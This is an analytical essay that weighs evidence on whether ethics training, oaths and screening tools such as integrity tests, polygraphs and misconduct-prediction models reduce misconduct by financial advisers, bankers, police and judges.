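Financial advisers are easier to study in large numbers than judges. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, puts the number of American investment advisers and sales representatives at 630,000, and a public database called BrokerCheck lists their recorded misconduct. They are gatekeepers for clients who can't judge an investment themselves, and they may earn more by recommending the wrong one.

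The strongest evidence that ethics training improves conduct comes from the financial industry. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) examines a change to the Series 66, an exam that sales representatives take to qualify as investment advisers. Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80 per cent of the exam, and technical material such as market theory made up the rest. The split became even in January 2010, after calls for more technical training. The rules questions cover topics such as record-keeping and how advisers may charge, while the ethics questions cover the duty to put the client's interests first. Laws and ethics now make up 45 per cent of the exam, according to CertFuel's exam guide, *Series 66 Ethics & Fiduciary Obligations*.

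### A quarter less misconduct

Kowaleski and colleagues used data on nearly 1.2 million advisers and representatives from 2007 to 2017. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. For example, two advisers at one Denver branch in 2014 might have qualified in 2008 and 2011. They have the same boss and similar clients, so a ruthless employer or a bad year in the markets can't explain why one of them gets into more trouble. Advisers who passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

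About 8 per cent of advisers and representatives have some misconduct on their record, by Sutherland's count. The offences range from failing to explain a risk to forging a customer's signature and theft. The 8 per cent covers whole careers, and the share who offend in a single year is much smaller. Suppose it is six in 1,000 among people who passed the newer exam. A rate a quarter lower would be 4.5 in 1,000, or one fewer recorded case a year for about every 670 advisers with the older qualification. Among 100,000 advisers, that would mean 150 fewer cases a year, and regulators would only have to change some exam questions.

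BrokerCheck lists an offence only after a client, an employer or a regulator notices it. The older exam might therefore have reduced recorded misconduct partly by teaching some advisers to keep tidier files, which make a complaint easier to defeat. This probably matters more for disputed recommendations than for theft.

The exam's content made the most difference to the least experienced advisers. *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), an MIT Sloan press release on the study, reports that the content made little or no difference to advisers who already had misconduct on their record, and less difference in firms where misconduct was common. The police courses in Ghana and Mexico City also seemed to do least for the officers who most needed to improve. The police results were statistically weak, but a similar pattern in a study this large makes them easier to believe.

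### Selection, knowledge and cohorts

Candidates may have sorted themselves between the two exams, since those who dreaded the technical questions had a reason to take the exam before 2010. The older exam may also have screened out more people who cared little about the rules. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection does not fully account for the gap. The gap is widest among newcomers, which supports their conclusion, because newcomers have more to learn from an exam than veterans do and selection would not obviously produce this pattern.

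Another possibility is that the older exam simply taught more rules. Advisers already know that stealing from clients is illegal, so the researchers looked separately at fraud, theft and deception, and found a similar gap. They infer that the exam changed what advisers thought acceptable. That is reasonable, but advisers who study the rules also learn what happens to people who break them. Sutherland himself suggests that training raises the value advisers place on their reputation, as well as the psychological cost of misconduct. An adviser who is protecting a reputation is partly afraid of getting caught, and that fear doesn't deter misconduct that is unlikely to be discovered.

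Differences between cohorts are harder to dismiss. In any one year, people who passed the older exam have usually been advisers for longer, so firms have had more time to fire the dishonest ones, and those who remain will look more honest. There is also a bias in the other direction, because clients may take years to notice bad advice and the older group has given more of it. Kowaleski and colleagues compared people with similar experience, which helps. But two equally experienced advisers who passed different versions must have passed at different points in their careers, and that alone might affect how they behave. The problem is slight for people who qualified within a few months of January 2010, but more serious when comparing someone who qualified in 2007 with someone who qualified in 2014.

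The change also replaced ethics questions with technical ones, so its effects could come from less study of ethics or more study of technical material. Advisers who had studied more market theory might have felt readier to sell complicated products, which probably draw more complaints, but that would not explain more theft.

A real effect is still the most likely explanation, though it may be smaller than a quarter. The study is also the best evidence in this field that the effects of training can last, because the researchers followed some advisers for years after they qualified. But the exam differs from most ethics courses because people who don't learn the material can't do the job.

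### Leaving before the scandal

In 2016 it emerged that staff at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Many of the bank's advisers left, and those who had passed the older exam were the most likely to go. Kowaleski and colleagues found that the same was true at other firms, and that such departures predicted scandals that were not yet public. Walsh, in an MIT article also called *Can ethics be taught?*, reports that advisers who had passed the older exam were 6.5 per cent more likely to leave firms that later had a major scandal. If 100 out of 1,000 advisers would have left such a firm anyway, that means six or seven more would leave.

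Sutherland suggests that employees see early signs of trouble, such as aggressive selling or a boss who hires people with a history of misconduct, and that those with more ethics training are less willing to tolerate them. Those with more training might also have found it easier to get another job. Either way, a regulator could use the pattern as an inexpensive warning signal.

The result is less encouraging for the firm's clients. An adviser who resigns avoids taking part in misconduct but doesn't stop anyone else, and those who stay are on average more tolerant of it. The departures might therefore help cause the scandals they predict. An ethics course that prompts good people to leave a bad bank could make that bank worse, unless some of them tell a regulator why they left.

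### Why the law rewards having a programme

American law also rewards companies for training their staff. Under the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a judge calculates the range for a fine by multiplying a base amount by two numbers that depend on the company's culpability score. The score starts at five points, and an effective compliance and ethics programme, which must include training, can reduce it by three. On a base fine of $10 million, with no other adjustments, that lowers the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Judges rarely grant the reduction. Most firms stand to gain more before sentencing, because prosecutors consider a company's programme when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms to settle.

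Prosecutors can't monitor a bank's 50,000 employees, so it makes sense to offer the bank leniency in return for doing some of the monitoring. But they usually examine the bank's training after an offence, when they can easily confirm that staff attended a course but can hardly tell how many other offences it prevented. The bank therefore has a reason to buy the cheapest course that will look convincing later, and to keep careful attendance records. The guidelines do require the programme to be effective, and prosecutors ask whether it works in practice. However, the evidence a company can most easily produce is completion rates and quiz scores, and an employee who is willing to break the rules can still do well on a quiz about them.

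Employers have a similar incentive to provide sexual harassment training. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could protect themselves against certain harassment lawsuits by having training and a grievance procedure (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020, *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*). By then, about three-quarters of American companies had mandatory training.

Van Hoorn, quoted in the University of Groningen's *Organizational culture in the financial sector is not conducive to unethical behaviour*, calls sending bankers on an ethics course "window-dressing" and sees regulation as the only remedy left. He argues that bankers misbehave because of perverse incentives and the chance of getting away with it, and that their culture is no worse than anyone else's. He may be right about the causes, but the evidence from the adviser exam suggests that teaching can reduce misconduct even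 where the incentives stay the same.

For *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014) surveyed employees at a bank before and after it introduced ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported seeing less unethical behaviour, had better intentions and thought the organisation handled ethical problems better. They also attached more importance to the company's stated values, but only temporarily. Warren and colleagues point out that the lasting improvements conflict with the usual theory, in which people behave better because they have absorbed the organisation's values. Perhaps employees mainly learned from the session that managers had started to care about ethics.

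Employees' reports about their colleagues' behavior are a better measure than their reports about themselves. But new managers or tighter rules could also explain a change at one bank over two years. The result makes it less likely that the training was cosmetic, though it doesn't show how much misconduct the training prevented.

Surveys across companies add a little evidence. In one survey of 200 business professionals, those who had received anti-corruption training were more likely to reject common excuses for corruption, but employers that provide training may be the ones whose staff already rejected those excuses. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* summarises a 2014 study of 974 employees by Tenbrunsel and colleagues. Formal measures such as training and advice hotlines were associated with less deception, but only where employees felt strong informal pressure to break the rules. Elsewhere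 the association was weak at best.

That is close to the opposite of the adviser result, where ethics content mattered less in firms with widespread misconduct. The two findings could both hold if having a hotline to call helps someone under pressure more than remembering an exam she passed six years ago. But one study relies on surveys and the other on official records, so they may be measuring different things. A bank with a bad sales culture shouldn't rely on either finding.

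### Harassment training that made things worse

Training can also do harm. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, followed 805 American companies from 1971 to 2002. They measured the share of managers who were women rather than the number of harassment reports, because training can itself raise reports. They reasoned that harassment drives women out of their jobs, so a programme that reduces it should keep more of them.

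After companies introduced training for all employees, the share of managers who were white women fell by more than 5 per cent over the next few years (a relative fall, for example from 26 per cent to a little under 25). The shares of other groups of women did not change. When companies trained managers instead, the share of white women rose by more than 6 per cent and the shares of Black and Asian American women by about 5 per cent.

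Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to how the courses treated participants. Courses for employees typically listed forbidden acts and punishments, which implied that the men attending were suspects. In laboratory experiments with this type of training, men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass scored even higher afterwards. Courses for managers treated them as allies of the victims and taught them to spot trouble and step in.

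An obvious weakness of the study is that companies may adopt training because harassment has got worse. Women would then leave because of the harassment, whatever the course was like. This would not explain why the share of women rose after manager training, unless the companies that trained managers also took the problem more seriously. Dobbin and Kalev checked whether manager training had merely signalled that an employer favoured equality. If so, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it didn't.

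Their 2020 magazine article makes stronger claims than the data support, calling the programmes that the Supreme Court favoured "managerial snake oil". It reports, for instance, that the total number of women in management declined after companies set up grievance procedures. In the 2019 analysis, the average fall was statistically significant only for Asian American women. The share of women managers is also an indirect measure of harassment, since it depends on hiring and promotion too. The study is good evidence that mandatory training can backfire, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

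A compliance course that lists forbidden gifts and the penalties for taking them resembles the training that did badly. Firms might do better to teach staff to notice and stop bribery by others. In research that Dobbin and Kalev cite, soldiers who had taken this second kind of course were more likely than others to report four months later that they had intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking. But police officers in New Jersey also said after their training that they would intervene, and recorded use of force there did not fall.

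### Disguised customers in Dutch banks

Dutch researchers have tested ethics training by observing bankers directly. For his 2018 doctoral thesis, Job Harms worked with a bank to set up weekly meetings at which employees discussed ethical dilemmas, then sent in disguised customers to see what advice the employees gave. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) report in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* that he found a good deal of unethical advice and no effect of the programme. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Can bankers be more ethical and integer?* (2018), the way to make bankers more ethical has not yet been found.

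This is a more direct test of a company course than Warren and colleagues' surveys, so the null result deserves some weight, even though it can't exclude a small effect. It doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on the adviser exam. Disguised customers detect everyday advice that favours the bank, which is common and seldom gets anyone into trouble, whereas BrokerCheck records rarer offences that someone reported. Training may well deter acts that could end a career but do little about ordinary self-serving advice.

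The Netherlands also requires bankers to swear an oath. Senior executives have had to take it since 2013, and since 2015 every bank employee has had to promise, among other things, to put customers' interests first. According to *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (Loonen and Rutgers, 2016), the government had no empirical study to support the measure. Loonen and Rutgers asked bankers for their views on the oath and found that trust in it did not seem very high, according to the DutchNews article *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

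Weitzel and Kirchler tested whether reminding advisers of the oath changed what they recommended. They sent 51 trained actors to 201 branches of two large banks. Each actor wanted an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it. A Dutch budgeting institute advised someone in this position to keep about €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to pay for the car. An honest adviser would therefore suggest using the savings, but a loan would earn the bank interest and fees. The researchers chose at random how each conversation began:

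| How the customer opened | Branches | Advisers who mainly recommended the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the request | 67 | 46.3% |
| Complained that their own bank put profit first, and asked how this one protected clients | 67 | 35.8% |
| Asked what the bankers' oath was for | 67 | 29.9% |

Mentioning the oath cut the share of advisers who pushed the loan by about 16 percentage points. That is a large effect for one question, but the sample is small, and a simple comparison of the two groups is consistent with a true effect of anywhere from almost nothing to about 33 points. The general question about clients had no statistically significant effect. Weitzel and Kirchler take this as a sign that the oath does more than remind advisers of customers' interests, but the results for the two reminders differ by only four branches out of 67, far too few to support that conclusion.

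Another possible explanation is that advisers became more careful with a customer who looked likely to cause trouble. A customer who asks about the oath sounds like someone who reads the financial news and knows how to complain, and bankers are personally accountable for breaking the oath. In an earlier study that Weitzel and Kirchler cite, mystery shoppers who seemed financially knowledgeable got better advice.

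Nearly half of the advisers in the experiment, left to themselves, put the bank first despite having sworn not to. The experiment can't show what the oath achieved, because all the advisers had already taken it. The proportion who put the bank first may have been even higher before the oath, but nobody seems to have measured it. The oaths that worked in online experiments came just before the temptation, so a bank might do better to print the promise on the loan form, where the adviser and the customer would both see it.

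Before the results came out, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch officials and policy experts to predict them. The experts overestimated how much the reminders would help, and their predictions were less accurate than those of the public. Regulators therefore have reason to test such measures, even ones they favour, before making them compulsory.

### Regulators and compliance officers

Comparable studies of regulators or compliance officers are hard to find, and there may be none, even though these people decide whether everyone else's training is good enough. A compliance officer may teach the annual ethics course to a whole bank without anyone having tested whether such a course improves her own decisions.

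Part of the reason is that examiners have no public record like BrokerCheck, because a bank, unlike an adviser's client, has no reason to complain about a lenient examiner. Studies of how long examiners should stay with the same bank face a similar difficulty, but researchers can at least see who examined which bank and when.

Results from the adviser exam suggest that new examiners would benefit from a demanding test of rules and ethics, because new advisers learned the most from the exam and had to pass it. The results give less reason to expect such a test to prevent capture, because an examiner who has learned to notice that she is softening a finding must still defend the unwelcome version to her managers.

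A regulator could test such a course without waiting for a scandal. It could train a random half of its examination teams and keep every draft report. Outside reviewers who didn't know which teams had taken the course could then judge whether serious findings had been dropped or softened in the final version. Examiners who knew about the test might leave awkward findings out of their drafts, so the reviewers would also need to re-examine some of the banks from scratch.

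A method for testing compliance officers' ethics training already exists. A 2010 study by Sharman, which Weitzel and Kirchler mention, tested whether providers would set up anonymous shell companies without proof of identity. Researchers could train the compliance staff at a random half of such firms and send the same suspicious clients to all of them. They should also record how many files each officer has to clear in a day. An officer with 200 files to clear in one afternoon will approve clients without proper checks, whatever she learned in training, and the firm would gain more from hiring a second officer than from training the first one again.

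## Screening people before they are given power

Ethics training seemed to do least for the people most likely to offend, such as financial advisers with a record of misconduct. A regulator or police force could instead try not to appoint such people. The success of this approach wouldn't depend on whether training could change them, or for how long.

For screening to work, dishonesty has to be a fairly stable trait, so that people who would abuse an office differ from other candidates before they get it. A test has to detect that difference, and candidates must not be able to fake a good result. Enough good candidates must also pass the test.

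### Officers with a record

The police department in Independence, Ohio, let Timothy Loehmann resign after a "dangerous loss of composure" during firearms training. The Cleveland police then hired him without reading his personnel file, and he shot and killed Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old boy. Grunwald and Rappaport (2020) use this case to introduce *The Wandering Officer*, a study of all 98,000 full-time officers who worked for almost 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. In an average year, just under 1,100 serving officers, or 3 per cent, had been fired from an earlier police job.

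| Officer's history when hired | Share whom the new agency later fired | Average complaints to the state licensing board |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, never fired | 8.7% | 0.07 |
| New to policing | 10.5% | 0.08 |
| Fired from an earlier job, but not the last one | 14.7% | 0.12 |
| Fired from the last job | 18.4% | 0.13 |

Fired officers might end up in places where agencies fire more people. To test this, Grunwald and Rappaport compared them with never-fired officers hired by other agencies within 50 miles and 90 days, and the gap was nearly as wide (18.6 against 10.8 per cent). An agency might also watch an officer more closely if it knows he has been fired before. The complaint data don't rule this out, because most complaints start with an investigation by the officer's own agency.

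The gap probably reflects a lasting difference in conduct, and may understate it. Agencies presumably hire the fired officers who look most promising, and many of the others never work in policing again. *Badge of Impunity?*, by Grunwald, Rappaport and Rozema, found that discipline for serious misconduct made an officer's career in Florida at least six times as likely to end.

Reading a personnel file takes very little effort, so employers have little excuse for skipping it. But more than 80 per cent of the rehired officers were not fired from their new jobs. Previously fired officers were only 3 per cent of the total and about twice as likely as others to be fired, so replacing all of them with officers who had never been fired would reduce firings by only about 3 per cent.

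A large police department can also use its own records to predict which serving officers are more likely to commit misconduct. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, built a statistical model from the Chicago police's data on complaints, use of force, arrests, attendance and postings between 2010 and 2018. It estimated each officer's risk of on-duty misconduct over the next two years, counting only complaints that investigators upheld. About 1.9 per cent of all officers had such a complaint. Among the 1 per cent whom the model rated riskiest, 12.3 per cent did.

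That is a strong prediction by the standards of social science, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone. The riskiest 1 per cent came to about 120 officers a year, of whom roughly 15 later had a complaint upheld and 105 did not. Flagging the riskiest 5 per cent would still have caught only 22 per cent of the officers who later offended, because most misconduct came from the many officers who each posed a small risk.

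Even complaints that investigators did not uphold helped predict misconduct. Chicago upheld only about 3 per cent of complaints about on-duty conduct, and a model that ignored the rest lost nearly half of its ability to predict misconduct. Of the officers with the most complaints of any kind over five years, 5 per cent later had one upheld, compared with 3 per cent of officers who already had an upheld complaint. A department that destroys unproven complaints to protect its officers' reputations therefore loses some of its best evidence. Firing an officer over unproven allegations would be unfair, but a pattern of them seems a good enough reason for closer supervision.

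When Stoddard and colleagues adjusted the risk scores for activity and posting, 70 per cent of the officers flagged for on-duty misconduct stayed on the list. The adjustment addresses the objection that busy officers attract complaints because they make more arrests. Where the adjusted and unadjusted lists differed, the unadjusted one predicted misconduct better.

The quality of a department's investigations matters more. From 2017 Chicago upheld a larger share of complaints, probably because of body cameras and an overhaul of the agency that investigates complaints. Stoddard and colleagues trained one model on the older records and another on the newer ones, then tested both on the later period. Of the officers flagged only by the newer model, 22 per cent went on to offend, compared with 6 per cent of those flagged only by the older model. So a department that seldom upholds complaints will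 overlook some of its most dangerous officers, and may not notice.

### How much would removing the worst officers achieve?

When complaints against police are rare, a few officers can account for a large share of them by chance. If a city has 1,000 officers and five complaints, at most 0.5 per cent of officers account for all of them, even if every officer was equally likely to get one. Such figures are therefore misleading as support for the common claim that police misconduct is the work of a few bad apples. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, found that 2 per cent of Chicago officers accounted for 26 per cent of complaints about force over five years. But Chicago had only 2,566 such complaints and 11,283 officers. When Chalfin and Kaplan simulated assigning the complaints at random, the 2 per cent of officers with the most complaints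 still received 18 per cent of them.

They then simulated removing bad officers early. They took officers hired between 2000 and 2007, ranked them by complaints during their first 18 months, and replaced the worst tenth with officers from the middle of the ranking. Complaints about force over the next ten years would have fallen by only 6 per cent. With five years of records, removing the worst 5 per cent would have prevented slightly more than a tenth of later complaints. But Chicago dismisses fewer than 0.2 per cent of its officers a year, so even removing 5 per cent would be a drastic change.

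Another study of Chicago seems to support the bad-apple view, but its results are compatible with the simulation. According to the American Economic Association's summary, Rozema and Schanzenbach found that the 1 per cent of officers with the most allegations generated almost five times as many lawsuit payouts as others. Replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million between 2009 and 2014. At that rate, the 1 per cent account for about 5 per cent of payouts. Those are worth preventing, but other officers account for the remaining 95 per cent.

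Chalfin and Kaplan acknowledge that their simulation leaves out deterrence. Officers who see a colleague lose his job over a long list of complaints may behave better, which could make the effect much larger than 6 per cent. That improvement would come from the threat of punishment, though, and would not depend on predicting anyone's character.

The records show that misconduct is moderately stable, at least for violence and rudeness. They are much less informative about bribery, because people seldom complain when both sides gain. Some of the stability may come from the job rather than the person, because an officer who stays with the same corrupt or violent colleagues is likely to keep behaving as they do.

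### Integrity tests

Most candidates for a first post have no record in office, so employers have to look for other signs of honesty. Many companies use integrity tests, questionnaires that ask about theft, rule-breaking and attitudes to dishonesty, or about personality traits thought to accompany such behaviour. Gans-Morse and colleagues found that research on screening civil servants is scarce, so the evidence comes mainly from ordinary workplaces.

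Researchers measure how well a test works by correlating its scores with later behaviour, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 such correlations and concluded that integrity tests were substantially useful. Its best-known figure, 0.41, measures how well the tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance, not honesty.

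Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, applied stricter standards to 104 studies and got a correlation of only 0.15 with job performance. Their estimates for misconduct at work, which include theft and other harmful behaviour, depend heavily on who reported it:

| Source of information about misconduct | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
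| All sources together | 0.32 |
| Employees' own reports | 0.42 |
| Employers' records | 0.15 |
| Other people's reports | 0.11 |

The high figure for employees' own reports is suspect because it may partly measure candour. An employee who admits on the test to having stolen will probably also admit it on a later survey, whereas a careful liar will look honest on both. Employers' records miss most of what employees get away with, which makes a good test look worse than it is. The true figure is probably between 0.15 and 0.42, and the lower end seems safer for a gatekeeper who hides misconduct well.

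Test publishers produced much of the research and have an interest in the results. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' analysis, publishers' own studies found a correlation of 0.27 between test scores and job performance, compared with 0.12 in studies by others. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), Harris, Jones and colleagues argued that the new results confirmed a meaningful link between test scores and misconduct, and that the cautious conclusions came from the analysis's limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria.

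The two groups of studies may have reached different results because they covered different tests or jobs, so the gap between them doesn't prove that publishers distorted their results. The gap also concerns job performance, so it is little help in judging whether the tests detect dishonesty. Both sides agree that the tests do so to some extent. A ministry thinking of buying a test should still ask for results from someone who doesn't sell it.

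A bigger problem for gatekeepers is that the tests may miss a corrupt judge who is punctual and charming. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a related technical report, found that the tests predict broadly disruptive behaviour, such as frequent absence and quarrels with supervisors, better than theft alone.

Faking seems to weaken the tests without making them worthless. The same report warns that studies of current employees may overestimate how well a test works on applicants, as one would expect if people answer more carefully when a job is at stake. The tests still had some value in studies that followed real applicants and didn't rely on their own accounts of their behaviour. It is doubtful that this would hold for a would-be judge or bank examiner, who is likely to be better than most applicants at working out which answer the employer wants and has more to gain from giving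 it.

A cheating game might be harder to fake because candidates could lose money by being honest. But the usual versions can't identify who lied, and candidates who knew the game was part of the selection process would have a strong reason to play honestly.

### Two hundred candidates

Even a fairly good test can reject far more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose that 200 people apply for a powerful office and ten of them would abuse it. A test that catches 70 per cent of the abusers but wrongly rejects 20 per cent of everyone else would reject seven abusers and 38 honest applicants.

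| | Would abuse the office | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Admitted | 3 | 152 | 155 |

The test has cut the share of abusers from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent. It has rejected seven of the ten dishonest candidates, but also 38 of the 190 honest ones, so more than four in five of the people it rejected were honest. This happened because honest candidates far outnumbered dishonest ones, so rejecting 20 per cent of the honest group excluded more people than rejecting 70 per cent of the dishonest group.

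Suppose that eight of those admitted are chosen at random to form a committee. The chance that the first member is honest is 152 out of 155. If so, the chance that the second is also honest is 151 out of 154, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives about an 85 per cent chance that all eight are honest, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that at least one would abuse the office. Without the test, that chance would have been 34 per cent, so screening more than halves the risk.

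The invented test's correlation of 0.26 with abuse is also rather generous, since Van Iddekinge and colleagues found 0.15 when they used employers' records. A test with a correlation of 0.15 that also rejected 45 people would catch only about five of the ten abusers, and the committee's risk would then be about 24 per cent.

Whether an employer can accept losing honest candidates depends partly on how many people it needs. An employer with 20 posts can lose 38 honest candidates and still fill them easily. If it has 180 posts, it must take back 25 of the people it rejected or leave those posts empty. In the Florida data, officers fired from their last job moved, on average, from agencies that spent $87,000 per officer to agencies that spent $78,000, while never-fired officers who changed jobs moved to agencies that spent more. Screening by the better agencies may therefore push some of the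 riskiest officers towards towns with too little money to be selective.

An employer with enough time could ask former employers about the 45 candidates who failed the test, and reject only those whose histories gave real cause for concern. This would save many of the 38 honest people from rejection, provided the follow-up was more accurate than the test.

### Polygraphs and the search for very rare offenders

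Screening works much less well when fewer than one person in 20 is an offender. A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes them. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined whether US agencies could use polygraphs to find spies among their staff. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time (an accuracy index of 0.90), and thought that real polygraphs were less accurate than this.

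| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the second, it has to investigate only 41, but eight spies keep their jobs and can cite their passing results.

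Polygraph screening for spies is unreliable mainly because spies are rare. The National Research Council calculated the results for a test that catches half of all liars. If police use it on suspects who are as likely to be guilty as innocent, 81 per cent of those who fail are lying. If an agency uses it on staff of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, 0.4 per cent of those who fail are lying. A detective could therefore be right that the polygraph works on suspects but wrong to recommend it for screening staff.

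All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate the polygraph's accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. An examiner investigating an incident can ask a suspect whether he took a particular file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may be unsure of the answer. The Council also warned that people can learn to alter the responses that a polygraph measures. Spies have the strongest reason to learn, and a foreign government may be willing to teach them.

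Polygraphs may still do some good, because people who believe that the machine works may confess or decide not to apply. But the evidence doesn't support that belief, and managers may share it. If they assume that everyone who passed is loyal, they may relax other precautions and make a spy's work easier.

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using polygraphs in 2006 to screen people without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Congress had already restricted private employers' use of the tests in 1988. Before then, an estimated 400,000 workers had suffered adverse consequences from them, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono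 and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed later research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the National Research Council's main conclusions still stood.

### Psychological tests for police recruits

Many American police departments have a psychologist assess recruits, typically with an interview and a long questionnaire such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Clinicians designed that questionnaire to help diagnose mental disorders, so it may well identify a recruit who is paranoid or dangerously impulsive. There is no particular reason to expect it to detect a calm, sociable person who intends to take bribes.

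Chalfin and Kaplan cite several studies that found it difficult to predict, when hiring police officers, which ones would cause the most trouble. A recruit's history seems to help somewhat. Kane and White compared New York officers dismissed for misconduct with their police academy classmates. The dismissed officers were more likely to have had a criminal record or disciplinary problems in earlier jobs. A background check can find both without relying on a candidate's own answers.

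Researchers can't easily tell how good any of these tests are, because departments don't hire the people who fail. Suppose a questionnaire correctly identified every violent applicant and the department rejected them all. Among the officers it hired, scores would have no relation to violence, and a researcher might conclude that the questionnaire was useless. If the department had instead rejected only harmless people, the data on serving officers could look the same.

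A department could find out whether a new test predicts misconduct by giving it to recruits, sealing the results, and hiring without looking at them. After five years it could compare the scores with the officers' conduct. Such studies may be uncommon because an officer with a very poor score might kill someone in the meantime, and the department would have had the score without reading it. The department could reduce this risk by keeping its existing checks and sealing only the results of the new test.

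Arnold Ventures' *Using Data to Stop Police Misconduct Before It Starts* describes a proposal by Ludwig, Fitzpatrick and Chalfin to collect more detailed information from applicants and use it to predict misconduct. Screening at hiring is appealing because union rules often make it hard to dismiss officers once complaints have accumulated. But the Chicago model used years of on-the-job conduct and still missed most future offenders, so a model that has only application data will probably do worse. Small departments would also struggle to build one, since Stoddard and colleagues found that their model performed substantially worse when they reduced the data to the size of a smaller force.

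### Who applies

In the example of 200 candidates, 5 per cent would abuse the office. If 10 per cent would, the same test would admit six abusers and 144 honest people, and a committee of eight chosen from them would have a 28 per cent chance of including an abuser. That is not much lower than the chance if the committee were chosen from the original candidates without a test. Attracting more honest applicants could therefore be as valuable as testing those who apply.

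Public office seems to attract honest people in some countries but not in others. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang asked Indian university students to roll dice and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Among government nurses given the same task, those who reported suspiciously high numbers were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This makes the student result more convincing, because it suggests that the task measures something that also affects behaviour on the job.

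Hanna and Wang found that selecting for ability did not change the average level of dishonesty among the applicants. A competitive exam doesn't seem to favour honest applicants, though it may have other benefits, such as making it harder for a minister to appoint a relative.

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, students who wanted public-sector jobs cheated less in a dice game than those who didn't. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred private firms, which paid better. Barfort and colleagues infer that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark.

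Evidence from Russia doesn't fit the natural explanation that corrupt governments attract people who want bribes and clean ones attract people who want to serve, which would make both corruption and honesty self-sustaining. Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption Is Widespread*, found that students at two Russian universities who preferred public-sector careers were more generous and less willing to cheat or bribe in experimental games. Students drawn to the federal civil service were a partial exception and in some ways resembled those who wanted private-sector jobs.

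Perhaps people who want bribes aim for particular posts, such as customs or the traffic police, so an average for the whole public sector hides them. The three studies also relied on what students said they wanted. Some of those students will never apply, and a government may not hire those who do. Researchers could get better evidence by giving the game to actual applicants for several kinds of post and promising them that recruiters would never see the results.

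Recruiters can act on these findings only cautiously. In Ghana, the police course seemed to help mainly officers who had joined to serve the community, so a force might want to advertise the job to people with that motive. Asking applicants about their motives at the interview would hardly identify these people, because anyone who wanted the job for the bribes would give the same answer.

### Who selects

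Attracting honest applicants does little good if the person choosing among them prefers loyal ones. In 2010, Pakistan transferred the power to appoint High Court judges from the president to a judicial commission in which other judges played the main part. *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges* (Mehmood, 2021) studied about 8,500 cases from 1986 to 2019 in which the state was a party. The state won about 50 per cent of cases before the reform and about 40 per cent after it.

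Lawyers had led a mass movement against President Musharraf in 2007, and military rule had ended in 2008. Either could have made judges bolder. Mehmood therefore used the judges' mandatory retirement age of 62 to isolate the reform's effect. Some groups of judges included members who turned 62 in 2010, and the new commission chose their replacements. In other groups, nobody turned 62 that year, so the president's appointees stayed. The judges' birth dates were unrelated to the reform, and the two kinds of group had otherwise similar cases.

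A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of judges chosen by the commission reduced the state's success rate by about 2 points. If the relationship is linear, replacing every judge would reduce it by about 20 points, although that is a large extrapolation. The state's success rate did not change when the president replaced judges who retired between 2007 and 2009, which suggests that the reduction did not happen simply because the judges were new.

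The effect appeared in politically important cases, especially those in which the government had taken people's land or violated their rights. It did not appear in ordinary criminal cases, where the president presumably didn't care who won. Mehmood calculates that if the president had appointed every judge, the government would have taken about $390 million more in land each year. That figure depends on several assumptions, including the value that judgments put on the land, so it suggests that the effect was large but isn't a precise estimate.

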